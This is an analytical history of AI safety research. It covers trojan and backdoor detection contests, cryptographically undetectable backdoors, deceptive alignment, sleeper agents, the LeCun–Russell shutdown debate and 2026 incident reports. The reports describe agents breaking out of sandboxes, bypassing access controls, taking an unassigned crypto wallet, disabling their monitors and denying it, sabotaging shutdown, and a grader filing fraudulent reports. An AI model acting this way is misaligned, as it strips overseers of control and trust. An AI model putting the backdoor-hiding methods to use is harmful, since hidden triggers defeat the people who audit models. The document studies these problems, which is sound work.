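The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. IARPA's summary, *TrojAI* (2024), defines trojans as "intentional, malicious attacks" and describes the programme's aim as detecting them in a completed system. The agencies expected to use outside suppliers' models without seeing the training data, so detectors had to work from the finished model.

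The programme ran in rounds. Evaluators, notably at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trained collections of clean and trojaned models, research teams submitted detectors, and a public leaderboard showed the scores. The rounds began with image classifiers in June 2020, then added several language tasks in 2021 and object detection and malicious PDF detection in 2022. Later rounds covered agents and large language models. In 2022 IARPA also extended the programme to removing trojans as well as detecting them.

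*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches to detection. The first looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is quick, and works best on small models when the defender has other models to compare them with. The second works backwards from the model to the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. It takes far more computation but was arguably the most successful in the contests. Detectors built for images often failed on language, and adapting them took a great deal of work. The evaluators also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model has learned without anyone planting them, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these too, and because they exist, finding a trigger does not prove that someone planted it.

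By 2022 detectors often did well on standard trojans, but few people had tested them on trojans designed to escape detection. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a NeurIPS competition set up to do so. Its main measure was the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 50%. On trojans that the organisers made harder to find, Neural Cleanse scored 73.7% and the winning team 99.98%. Other entrants competed to plant trojans that existing detectors would miss. The organisers then used one of the best of these methods to build 500 trojaned digit classifiers, mixed them with 500 clean ones, and gave them to the detection teams. Neural Cleanse scored 60.3% on this set, and two teams scored 100%.

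This result is the opposite of the one for image defences, where attackers kept winning. In both cases the side that moved last did well, and the competition ended before anyone could design a trojan to evade the winning detectors. Entrants in the main detection contest could also train their detectors to recognise this kind of tampering using a large set of networks already labelled as clean or trojaned, which a defender facing an unknown attacker doesn't have.

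Locating the trigger was much harder than detecting that one existed. The best team's outline of the trigger overlapped the true one by 28.4%, compared with 6.6% for the best existing method. Attempts to recover planted triggers in a similar 2023 contest did little better than chance, according to *What progress have we made on automated auditing*.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

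In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. They imagine a bank that hires a firm called Snoogle to train a classifier for loan applications. Snoogle keeps a secret key and sells loan applicants a service that changes the last few digits of the amount they request so that the bank always approves the loan.

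In their definition, a malicious training procedure returns a classifier *h̃* and a key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x′* that gets the opposite answer:

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in reasonable (polynomial) time can tell *h̃* from an honestly trained classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability in two importantly different settings.

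Snoogle can hide a backdoor in any model if the bank can only submit inputs and see the answers. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a key can produce but anybody can check. The altered classifier checks each input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. Even somebody who has seen several doctored applications can't make a new one. The proof assumes only that the signature scheme is secure, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden if the bank inspects the model itself.

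The stronger result holds even when the bank has the full description of the model and its training data. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, in which the data pass through a layer of random numbers and training adjusts only what follows. Snoogle trains the model faithfully but draws the random numbers from a source with a hidden pattern. To notice the pattern, the bank would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is intractable. A similar proof, under a different assumption, covers simple networks with one hidden layer.

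The stronger theorem does not extend to deep networks trained in the usual way, including every modern language model. Neither result implies that most backdoors are hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) draws the same distinction in its title.

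Users may also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that Snoogle ran the agreed procedure. It could also add noise to each application, as in randomised smoothing, but this works only if the bank knows roughly how large the doctored changes are. A little further training is not a reliable fix, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature backdoor can survive it. In 2025 Goldwasser and three other researchers published a paper on removing backdoors without detecting them.

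### Deceptive alignment

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a model that would also pass its tests and misbehave later, though nobody had tampered with it. The model would itself search for ways to achieve some objective, but that objective would differ from the one used in training. If the model understood that training would change it whenever it scored badly, it would have a reason to score well during training. Hubinger and his colleagues called this deceptive alignment and described it as a "hypothetical phenomenon".

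Their example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own aim is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and only the first two runs are training. If it goes to B during training, the trainer changes its aim to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its aim and can reach B in the remaining three.

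For this to happen, the model must have an objective that extends beyond the next update to its weights. It must represent the fact that training is selecting it for some objective, and have some idea of what that objective is. It must also predict that the threat of modification will end, which gives it a reason to look for signs that training is over. Hubinger and colleagues list several such signs, including an unusually long run and the solution to a problem too hard to solve during training.

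Removing all such signs would make deception less rewarding without making it pointless. If the robot cannot tell which run it is in and goes to B with probability *p* each time, its expected number of visits to B is

$$p+(1-p)\,p+3p\,(1-p)^2$$

This is highest, at about 1.13, when *p* is 5/9. (The paper gives the best *p* as about 0.61, but its stated rules lead to 5/9.) The robot would then gain only slightly by pretending, and would give itself away during training about 80% of the time.

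| | Planted backdoor | Deceptive alignment, as described in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A pattern fixed by the attacker | Any evidence that modification is no longer a threat |
| Hidden behaviour | An output chosen by the attacker | Whatever serves the model's own objective at the time |
| Origin | A person with access to the data, training or weights | Ordinary training, with nobody intending it |
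| Model of its overseers | None needed | Must understand that training is selecting it for an objective |

The comparison between backdoored and deceptive models works best for testing. Either kind of model can have excellent average performance because the tests leave out the situation that triggers its hidden behaviour. The defender needs either to produce that situation or to find some trace of the behaviour inside the model. A failure to detect planted backdoors would therefore suggest that deceptive models will be hard to detect too.

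Success at detecting backdoors would be weaker evidence about detecting deceptive models. Neural Cleanse relies on a small trigger that works on every input, and a deceptive model might respond to a whole situation it had never encountered. Detectors in the 2022 competition could learn from hundreds of trojaned networks, but nobody had a collection of deceptive models. A model that understands its overseers could also change its behaviour when they change their tests, whereas a backdoor stays as the attacker left it. However, nobody would be designing a deceptive model to defeat a detector. Snoogle's undetectable backdoor depends on careful cryptography, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce that.

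Hubinger and colleagues called their account of how training might lead to deception "speculative". Much of the appeal of using planted backdoors as a substitute for deceptive models was that any student could build a backdoor in 2019, when deceptive models were still hypothetical.

### Who made the comparison

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (June 2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika explicitly linked trojans to the delayed betrayals that Bostrom had warned of, writing that trojans "provide a microcosm for studying treacherous turns". Hendrycks had helped to put trojans on a general agenda for safety research a year earlier. The two argued that either an outside attacker or a misaligned AI could hide bad behaviour and have it emerge at a chosen moment. They hoped that tools for reconstructing triggers might one day reveal an agent's secret plans. They also helped to organise the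 Trojan Detection Challenge. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supported much of the work on AI risk, paid for the prizes.

Most security researchers described backdoors as sabotage by a person. Gu and colleagues advised users on choosing a trustworthy supplier and downloading models safely, Goldwasser and colleagues wrote about dishonest service providers, and industry threat lists included poisoned data as a form of sabotage. Their work did not depend on comparing backdoors to deceptive alignment, which is probably why the comparison caused so little argument. A researcher who thought deceptive alignment was science fiction could still enter the competition, build a better detector and publish the result as security research.

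### Backdoors in language models

In 2024 Hubinger and other researchers used backdoors to study deception directly in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to be helpful under normal conditions but to do something harmful, such as writing insecure code, when the prompt indicated a later year. According to Reese and colleagues, the behaviour survived the standard kinds of safety training. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour without removing it. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

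This is good evidence that safety training can leave a hidden behaviour in place while making the model look safe. But the researchers planted the behaviour, so the result doesn't measure how often ordinary training would produce it.

Other work has shown that an attacker needs to poison very little training data. Reese and colleagues describe one study that poisoned 0.1% of a language model's initial training data and tested four kinds of attack. The effects of three lasted through later safety training. For the simplest kind, which makes the model useless on demand, 0.001% was enough. Triggers have also become harder to search for. Early ones were patches of pixels or particular words, but they can now be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that the older detection methods are obsolete for large language models. They also consider complete removal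 of a trojan an unsolved problem, even after a defender has found it.

Theoretical work avoids some of these problems. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center, treats the attacker as a worst-case assumption about what training might do. The defender receives a model and one input, and must decide whether the input triggers a backdoor. With unlimited computation, the defender can do this if the backdoored model is close enough to the original. With realistic limits, the attacker can prevent detection, again by using cryptography with a secret key. A defender who knew the key would still detect the trigger, so Hilton suggests monitoring the training data and the model during training instead of relying on an inspection at the end.

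The TrojAI evaluators also tried to produce a treacherous turn in agents without planting one, the subject of *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues, 2025). They added a signal representing an observer to simple environments and set the rewards so that an agent would gain from such a turn. According to Reese and colleagues, no agent developed one on its own, though the evaluators could easily plant similar behaviour by poisoning the training data. The result probably depends on the environment, since DeepMind's gridworld agents had learned in 2017 to take a forbidden short cut only when their supervisor was away. The TrojAI agents were also small, and nothing suggests that they could model their overseers, as deceptive alignment requires.

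## The LeCun–Russell exchange (2019) and the charge that worst-case scenarios were untestable

The TrojAI evaluators wanted to know whether an agent would turn on its overseers without anyone planting that behaviour. In September 2019, several prominent AI researchers had argued on Facebook about whether a machine with an ordinary goal would ever have a reason to do so.

The exchange began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article in *Scientific American* (LeCun and Zador, 2019). Yann LeCun was Facebook's chief AI scientist and had recently shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Anthony Zador is a neuroscientist. They argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in our primate ancestors, but orangutans are intelligent and live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador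 reasoned that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people give them.

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (Pace, 2019) preserved the thread that followed. One commenter, Elliot Olds, wrote that the people most worried about AI do not assume it has any instincts. Olds argued that a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist a shutdown because it can't make money while it is off. This illustrates instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had argued for this claim in 2008, and Bostrom later named it.

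### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, supported Olds with a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, moves to a new state and collects a reward. In Russell's example, the agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell pointed out that the best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody has given the agent hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

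Russell gave no figures, but it is easy to supply some. Let the coffee be worth 1, and let *p*, the chance that the human switches the robot off before the coffee arrives, be 1%. A robot that leaves the human alone can expect 0.99. A robot that presses the button gets the full 1. The gain is only a hundredth of a cup of coffee, but nothing in the objective weighs against it. Now let the designer subtract a penalty *c* for pressing the button. The robot will press it only if

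$$1-c > 1-p, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad c < p$$

With a penalty of 0.02, pressing is worth 0.98 and the robot leaves the human alone.

Russell was right that the goal alone can give the robot a reason to disable the human, and LeCun was right that one extra term in the objective can remove that reason, but the term is hard to choose. If the human has a 50% chance of switching the robot off, the penalty for disabling the human has to exceed half the value of the coffee. LeCun also observed that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has brought the coffee, which is true if it only has to fetch one cup. But suppose it has 1,000 cups to fetch, with a 1% chance of being permanently shut down before each. If it leaves the human alone, it can expect to deliver about 99 cups, so only a penalty worth more than 901 cups would stop it from disabling the human.

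Zador asked who had decided that switching off the human was the best solution. He said people might retaliate, or build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robots. In the same arithmetic, if pressing the button carries a chance *q* of retaliation that stops the coffee, the robot presses it only if *p* is greater than *q* + *c*, so a 2% risk of retaliation is enough to deter it even without a penalty. Russell answered that he had described the best solution to the problem as he had defined it, and that Zador was denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador replied that if the task is to find two numbers that add up to 4, then 642 and −638 will do, but few people would think of them.

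This is a reasonable point about robots that kill people. However, Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot would do better to put an impenetrable force field around its off-switch, and Russell replied that designers want to prevent that too. A penalty on Russell's button would not prevent it. Interfering with the switch in some way is a common solution, even if killing the human is a rare one.

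### Brakes, corrections and guardian machines

LeCun mainly answered that nobody would build such a machine. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful system an open-ended objective without safeguards, and rather incompetent to leave out a way of adding new safeguards. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, also asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values, though she agreed that aligning them was still a research problem. Richard Mallah replied that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

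Russell said that designers leave out the brakes all the time, because they usually assume that an AI system's objective is fixed and already known. LeCun then mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He thought a company should change the objective when bad effects appear, as Facebook had. Russell thought the example proved his own case, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were right about Facebook, which corrected the objective, but only after years of use.

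LeCun and Russell disagreed in the same way about LeCun's claim that existential threats to humanity have to be designed as such. Russell offered fossil-fuel companies as a counterexample. He wrote that nobody created corporations to endanger humanity, but that they maximise a fixed objective, profit, and had outmanoeuvred everyone else over climate change. LeCun regarded this as a problem of law and economics, unrelated to AI.

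By the end of the thread LeCun had listed what he thought they agreed on: nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective, must do so whenever bad effects emerge, and should have an easy way to train parts of that objective through ordinary interaction. He therefore accepted that optimisers exploit flawed objectives, but rejected the idea that people might accidentally build a machine that was dangerous enough to threaten humanity and whose objective they could not change.

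But the coffee example applies to correction as well as shutdown. An engineer who is about to make the robot fetch tea instead would stop it from fetching coffee, just as one who is about to switch it off would, and *p* can stand for the chance of either. LeCun thought machines would be much easier to correct than people or companies because engineers can edit a machine's objectives directly, but this is true if the machine lets them, which was the point in dispute.

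Russell proposed that machines should be uncertain about what people want instead of having fixed objectives. He and three colleagues had analysed a simple case in *The Off-Switch Game* in 2016. Suppose a robot thinks that a plan has a 90% chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 10% chance of being worth −5. If it acts alone, it can expect 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the owner can recognise a bad plan and switch the robot off, it can expect 0.9. The off-switch raises the expected value by 0.5, so the robot has a reason to leave it working. This result requires that the owner can tell good plans from bad ones and that the robot stays uncertain, and neither is easy to guarantee.

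LeCun proposed two further defences in case the safeguards failed. He wrote that even a very intelligent machine is physically vulnerable, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human. Although he thought the adversary was imaginary, he also proposed an adversarial defence against it, in which people would build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. He argued that the second machine would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He also suggested that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other AI systems, a little like the discriminator in a GAN, and later compared the guardian machines to the police.

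Bengio pointed out that learned critics such as discriminators tend to be biased, and that training a generator against a fixed discriminator does not work. The later Go experiments partly support LeCun, since an adversary trained only to beat KataGo needed far less computing power than KataGo did. But KataGo could not learn from those games, and a guardian that did not adapt could be beaten the same way by the machine it was guarding against.

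### The missing 0.1%

Bengio, who was mediating, thought the main disagreement was over whether people can deal with objectives that do not quite match what they want. He thought it reasonable to hope so but feared it was not certain. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell did not want to take that risk with humanity's existence. Neither side had given a figure. Zador accepted much of the summary but insisted that killer robots were a distraction from more serious problems.

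A score of 99.9% would be excellent on a benchmark, but a 99.9% chance that everyone alive survives still means an expected loss of about eight million lives. Amodei had told Wiblin two years earlier that 99.9% was not good enough for self-driving cars, where each failure harms only a few people. The overall odds would be lower if the figure applied to each powerful system rather than to the whole history of AI, because a thousand independent attempts at 99.9% have only a 37% chance of all succeeding.

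Bengio separately worried that even if safeguards exist, somebody greedy or careless may build a system without them. He added that as systems become more capable, they get better at exploiting gaps in their objectives and their mistakes do more harm, which leaves less time to notice and react. LeCun's plan to correct objectives when bad effects emerge depends on having that time.

### Predictions that nothing could refute

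LeCun also doubted that there was anything to argue about yet. Until someone had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous system with real intelligence, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". Other prominent researchers had raised similar objections for years, and interviewers heard the same ones from many less famous researchers. These objections combined several complaints that need different answers.

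Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, made the complaint about falsifiability most clearly. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, a September 2017 essay, he argued that when an imagined technology is far enough from anything people understand, nobody knows its limits, and no statement about it can be proved false. This is a good objection to some writing on AI risk. Yudkowsky's Omni Test, for instance, supposes an all-knowing and all-powerful AI, so no experiment on a real system could settle it. Barnett and colleagues were still making the complaint in 2025.

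The charge of untestability is a weaker objection to Russell's example. Russell called his point "a simple mathematical observation", and although experiments can't refute mathematics, they can show whether it applies to a given machine. Researchers can check whether a system pursues an objective across situations, can tell that something will interrupt it, and prevents the interruption when it can. An A2C agent in DeepMind's gridworlds had already disabled its off-switch in an experiment, though it found the button by trial and error and understood nothing about people.

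Some critics treated the worst case as testable. François Chollet, a deep learning researcher at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017) that self-improving systems such as science already exist, and that science advances at a roughly steady pace even though people put ever more resources into it. If his argument is good, the scenario he attacked is testable and the evidence so far counts against it. But his argument concerns the speed of progress, and Russell's coffee robot example does not depend on self-improvement.

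### Nothing yet to study

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, said in March 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019), which covered the Facebook argument, quoted a similar comparison from a 2019 book by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis. They wrote that worrying about such AI while robots still struggled to turn doorknobs was like people in the fourteenth century worrying about traffic accidents when better hygiene would have helped them more. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in *The New York Times* on October 31, 2019 that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would hardly misunderstand its instructions badly. She thought that speculation about aligning such a machine was no basis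 for policy until people knew more about what intelligence is.

Oren Etzioni tried to support the complaint with data. In September 2016 he asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence. Of those who answered, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never, and Etzioni concluded that experts did not think it was a threat. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that he had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about dates. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", even though he was worried about the risk. In a survey that Bostrom cited, which did cover danger, more than half of the leading researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically. In a published response,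 Etzioni said that scientists should judge statements about risk by data, and that his article had offered some.

Dafoe and Russell have the stronger argument, because a risk can be both distant and serious. They also doubted that experts can tell which risks are distant. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, probably the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, called getting energy from atoms "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story shows that such predictions can fail badly, though many predicted inventions never arrived. It also doesn't help researchers decide what to do now, which was a fair part of Ng and LeCun's complaint.

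Lists of reward hacking in real systems gave researchers concrete cases to examine. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind began collecting cases in 2018 under the name specification gaming, and by 2020 she and her colleagues had about 60. In one, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and hitting other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In another, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

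These cases are counterexamples to the charge that nobody had seen an optimiser exploit a flawed objective. But the lists collect striking examples, so they don't show how often such failures occur. In most cases the designers quickly saw the problem and repaired the reward, as LeCun would have expected, and the boat did not try to stop anyone from repairing its reward. The lists therefore support Russell's argument that objectives are hard to write more than his argument about machines that resist correction.

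### Attention and present harms

LeCun and Zador wrote that worry about the Terminator distracts people from real risks, including autonomous weapons, lost jobs and growing inequality. This complaint concerns how people spend limited time and money, so it would stand even if every scenario were possible and testable. It is hard to evaluate because nobody in the exchange showed that work on long-term risk had taken anything away from work on the risks LeCun and Zador listed.

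Etzioni had made a related complaint that gloomy predictions overlook the good AI could do by preventing medical errors and car crashes. Dafoe and Russell compared this to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because nuclear power might one day be cheap. The examples Russell gave on Facebook also blur the line between present and future harm. Social media feeds that maximise clicks were already in use, and he thought they went wrong for the same reason the coffee robot would.

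In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch and Krueger wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed extinction from AI at length, and they suggested several reasons. Computer scientists had no custom of writing about the possible harms of their inventions. Science fiction had made the idea of extinction from AI popular before researchers took it seriously. Most work that might help prevent extinction also applied to smaller problems, and researchers explained it in terms of those problems to be concrete. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* fits the last reason well, with its cleaning robot example and its complaint about "extreme scenarios".

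*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) classified the kinds of doubt about AI risk, compared them with scepticism about other scientific findings, and proposed ways to reduce them among AI researchers. Its weakness is that it explains why people avoid the subject without showing that they are wrong to avoid it. The comparison assumes that the danger is as well established as those other findings, and in 2021 the doubters had good reason to ask for more evidence.

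### Theorems about seeking power

Alexander Turner, a doctoral student, was trying to prove a version of instrumental convergence when the Facebook argument began. He thought both sides were confused and should have been asking how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, given an environment and beliefs about what the agent's goal might be. He and four colleagues answered that question in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2021.

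"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" measures the power of a position by how well an agent there could do on average across many possible goals. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If four different rewards are assigned to these states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the cases. An agent that cares only about where it ends up will therefore avoid shutdown in the other three quarters. If staying on offers 99 final states, it avoids shutdown in 99% of cases. The theorems extend this counting to any finite environment with the right symmetry, roughly one where the futures available after one choice include a copy of those available after another.

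This is a proper reply to Zador's objection because it counts all the ways of staying on together, whether or not any one of them is likely. But the theorems assume an agent that sees its whole situation and always acts optimally, and they give equal weight to every permutation of the rewards, which is not how designers choose objectives. LeCun's brakes amount to deliberately choosing from the minority of objectives for which shutdown is acceptable, and the theorems don't show how often designers will succeed.

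The assumption that agents act optimally is also doubtful. LeCun had said in the thread that engineers trained the systems of 2019 in advance and that the systems then ran without reference to the objective. Turner argued similarly in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that reward shapes a network's behaviour during training but does not necessarily become the network's goal.

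Turner reported that an early submission to NeurIPS received two very positive reviews and one very negative one, and that the negative reviewer had found real shortcomings. One reader who considered instrumental convergence a simple idea spent hours on the paper and still could not follow it. Turner rewrote the paper heavily and decided not to send the argument to LeCun until it had passed peer review.

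### Where the disputants stood in 2026

LeCun has not changed his mind. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents was "totally preventable". In July 2026, some of these agents had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. LeCun said that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". Later, in October, he told an audience in Seoul that AI taking over the world was science fiction, according to Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. He said that AI improves gradually, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear, and that developing it with proper standards is safer than building a jet.

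LeCun's account of the Hugging Face break-in may well be correct, but it is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2019, when he asked why anyone would be so stupid as to build a car without brakes. In 2026 he explained the break-in by saying that one of the leading laboratories had built bad safeguards. Bengio had worried about this kind of carelessness.

Bengio's views have changed the most. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that ChatGPT had made him realise progress was much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. In early 2026, as chair of the International AI Safety Report, he said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and pointed to signs of deception and cheating in leading models. Russell and Bengio both signed a statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing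 superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

### Incident reports as evidence

OpenAI's reports have largely answered the complaint that there is no system to study. In July 2026, the company reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that a model built for long tasks had failed during internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, then restored limited access. It began publishing individual cases in September and had described 19 by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

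In some of these cases, as in the coffee robot example, an agent with an ordinary task removed an obstacle that people had put in its way. One model was trying to get hospital data from a government website. When the site blocked its request, it got round the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records, although the question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its written reasoning. Another model used a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described the behaviour of OpenAI's long-running model in July as an early form of instrumental convergence.

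In two cases from October, agents interfered with oversight. On October 3, an agent repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), it had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a chat program, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In a case found three days later, an agent removed its monitor while copying the design of another program, then told the user it had not done so. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. The company said it had no satisfying explanation, and it does not know whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring.

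The coffee example would predict these two cases only if the monitors threatened the agents' tasks, and neither account describes such a threat. Overzealous reading of instructions explains the disabled alerts fairly well, but it explains the false denial less well. A 2025 experiment by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish tested Russell's prediction more directly. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. That instruction was a simple safeguard of the kind LeCun had in mind, and it worked in the other 93 runs.

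LeCun's other remedies also have a mixed record in the reports. Correction seems to help. In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. But a company can correct only what it notices, and OpenAI learned of three of the four cases it disclosed in mid-October, all from June, only in August or September. Guardian machines have also failed. The automated grader in the hospital case marked some of the offending answers correct, and Bengio argued that graders which miss cheating reward it and so make it more likely. In another case, the grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

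A list of incidents shows what models can do but not how often they do it, and OpenAI chose which cases to publish. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* noted that the company has distinguished between reporting incidents and reporting the properties of its models. OpenAI is now developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. Such a test could give agents the same coding job many times and vary how likely the monitor is to interrupt them. If Russell's reasoning describes these agents, they should disable the monitor more often as the chance of interruption rises, and less often as the penalty for disabling it grows. Agents that merely read their instructions too broadly should remove a harmless component as readily as a monitor.

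## The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix (2020) and machine learning security as a profession

Computer security professionals have long published reports of individual incidents, as OpenAI did in 2026, and had begun doing so for machine learning several years earlier. Between 2018 and 2022, they introduced agreed names and severity ratings for attacks on machine learning, red teams, and a public catalogue of cases, all of which other branches of security already had. They almost always assumed that the attacker was a person.

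### Spam filters before photographs

*Wild Patterns* (2017), by Biggio and Roli of the University of Cagliari, traces the study of attacks on machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a filter while leaving it readable. Many researchers instead date the field to the altered images of Szegedy and colleagues, a view the paper calls a misconception.

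Spam filters of the time were mostly linear, which made them easy to fool. Suppose a filter adds up a weight for each word and blocks any message that scores above zero. An advertisement scores 4.6, and words such as "meeting" have a weight of −1.6 each. If the spammer adds three of them, the score falls to −0.2 and the message gets through. If training had spread the weights more evenly, so that each good word had a weight of only −0.5, the spammer would need ten. Researchers had proposed this defence before 2010.

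Unlike most people who studied altered photographs, these researchers had opponents who responded. When filters learned to recognise suspicious words, spammers misspelled them. In 2005 spammers began putting their messages in pictures. Defenders then used software to read the text, so spammers covered the text with random patterns, much as websites distort letters to keep out spam programs.

Biggio and Roli wanted designers to simulate attacks before releasing a system instead of waiting for them. They turned the threat model into an optimisation problem. In simplified notation, let Φ(*x*) be every version of an input *x* that the attacker is able to produce, *k* what the attacker knows, and *A* how well the result serves the attacker's goal. The best attack is

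$$x^{\star}=\arg\max_{x'\in\Phi(x)}A(x',k)$$

For a spammer, Φ contains every wording that still sells the product. A norm ball is only one possible choice of Φ. Biggio and Roli also argued that a real attacker would rather fool a classifier by a wide margin than make the smallest change that works, though small changes are useful for measuring how sensitive the classifier is. They recommended plotting accuracy against the strength of the attack, because the classifier that does best with no attacker may be the first to fail as the attack gets stronger.

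Security researchers had also learned early that surviving a weak attack proves little. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the files. They suggested that the classifier's nonlinear design protected it. Later that year they joined Biggio, Roli and others in a paper that used gradients to evade nonlinear classifiers. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in seven image defences.

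Biggio and Roli conceded that a designer can simulate only attacks somebody has thought of. They considered "unknown unknowns" the real threat in many security problems and had no general solution.

### Failures with and without an attacker

Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center tried to list attacks and accidents together. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes eleven intentional failures, caused by an "active adversary", and six unintentional ones, in which a system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

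The first three unintentional failures are reward hacking, side effects and distribution shift. Kumar and colleagues illustrated side effects with the vase from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and distribution shift with the lava from DeepMind's gridworlds. The other three are errors on naturally occurring inputs, failures on noisy or tilted images, and testing in unrealistic conditions, for which Kumar and colleagues borrowed Gilmer's example of a stop sign blown over by the wind.

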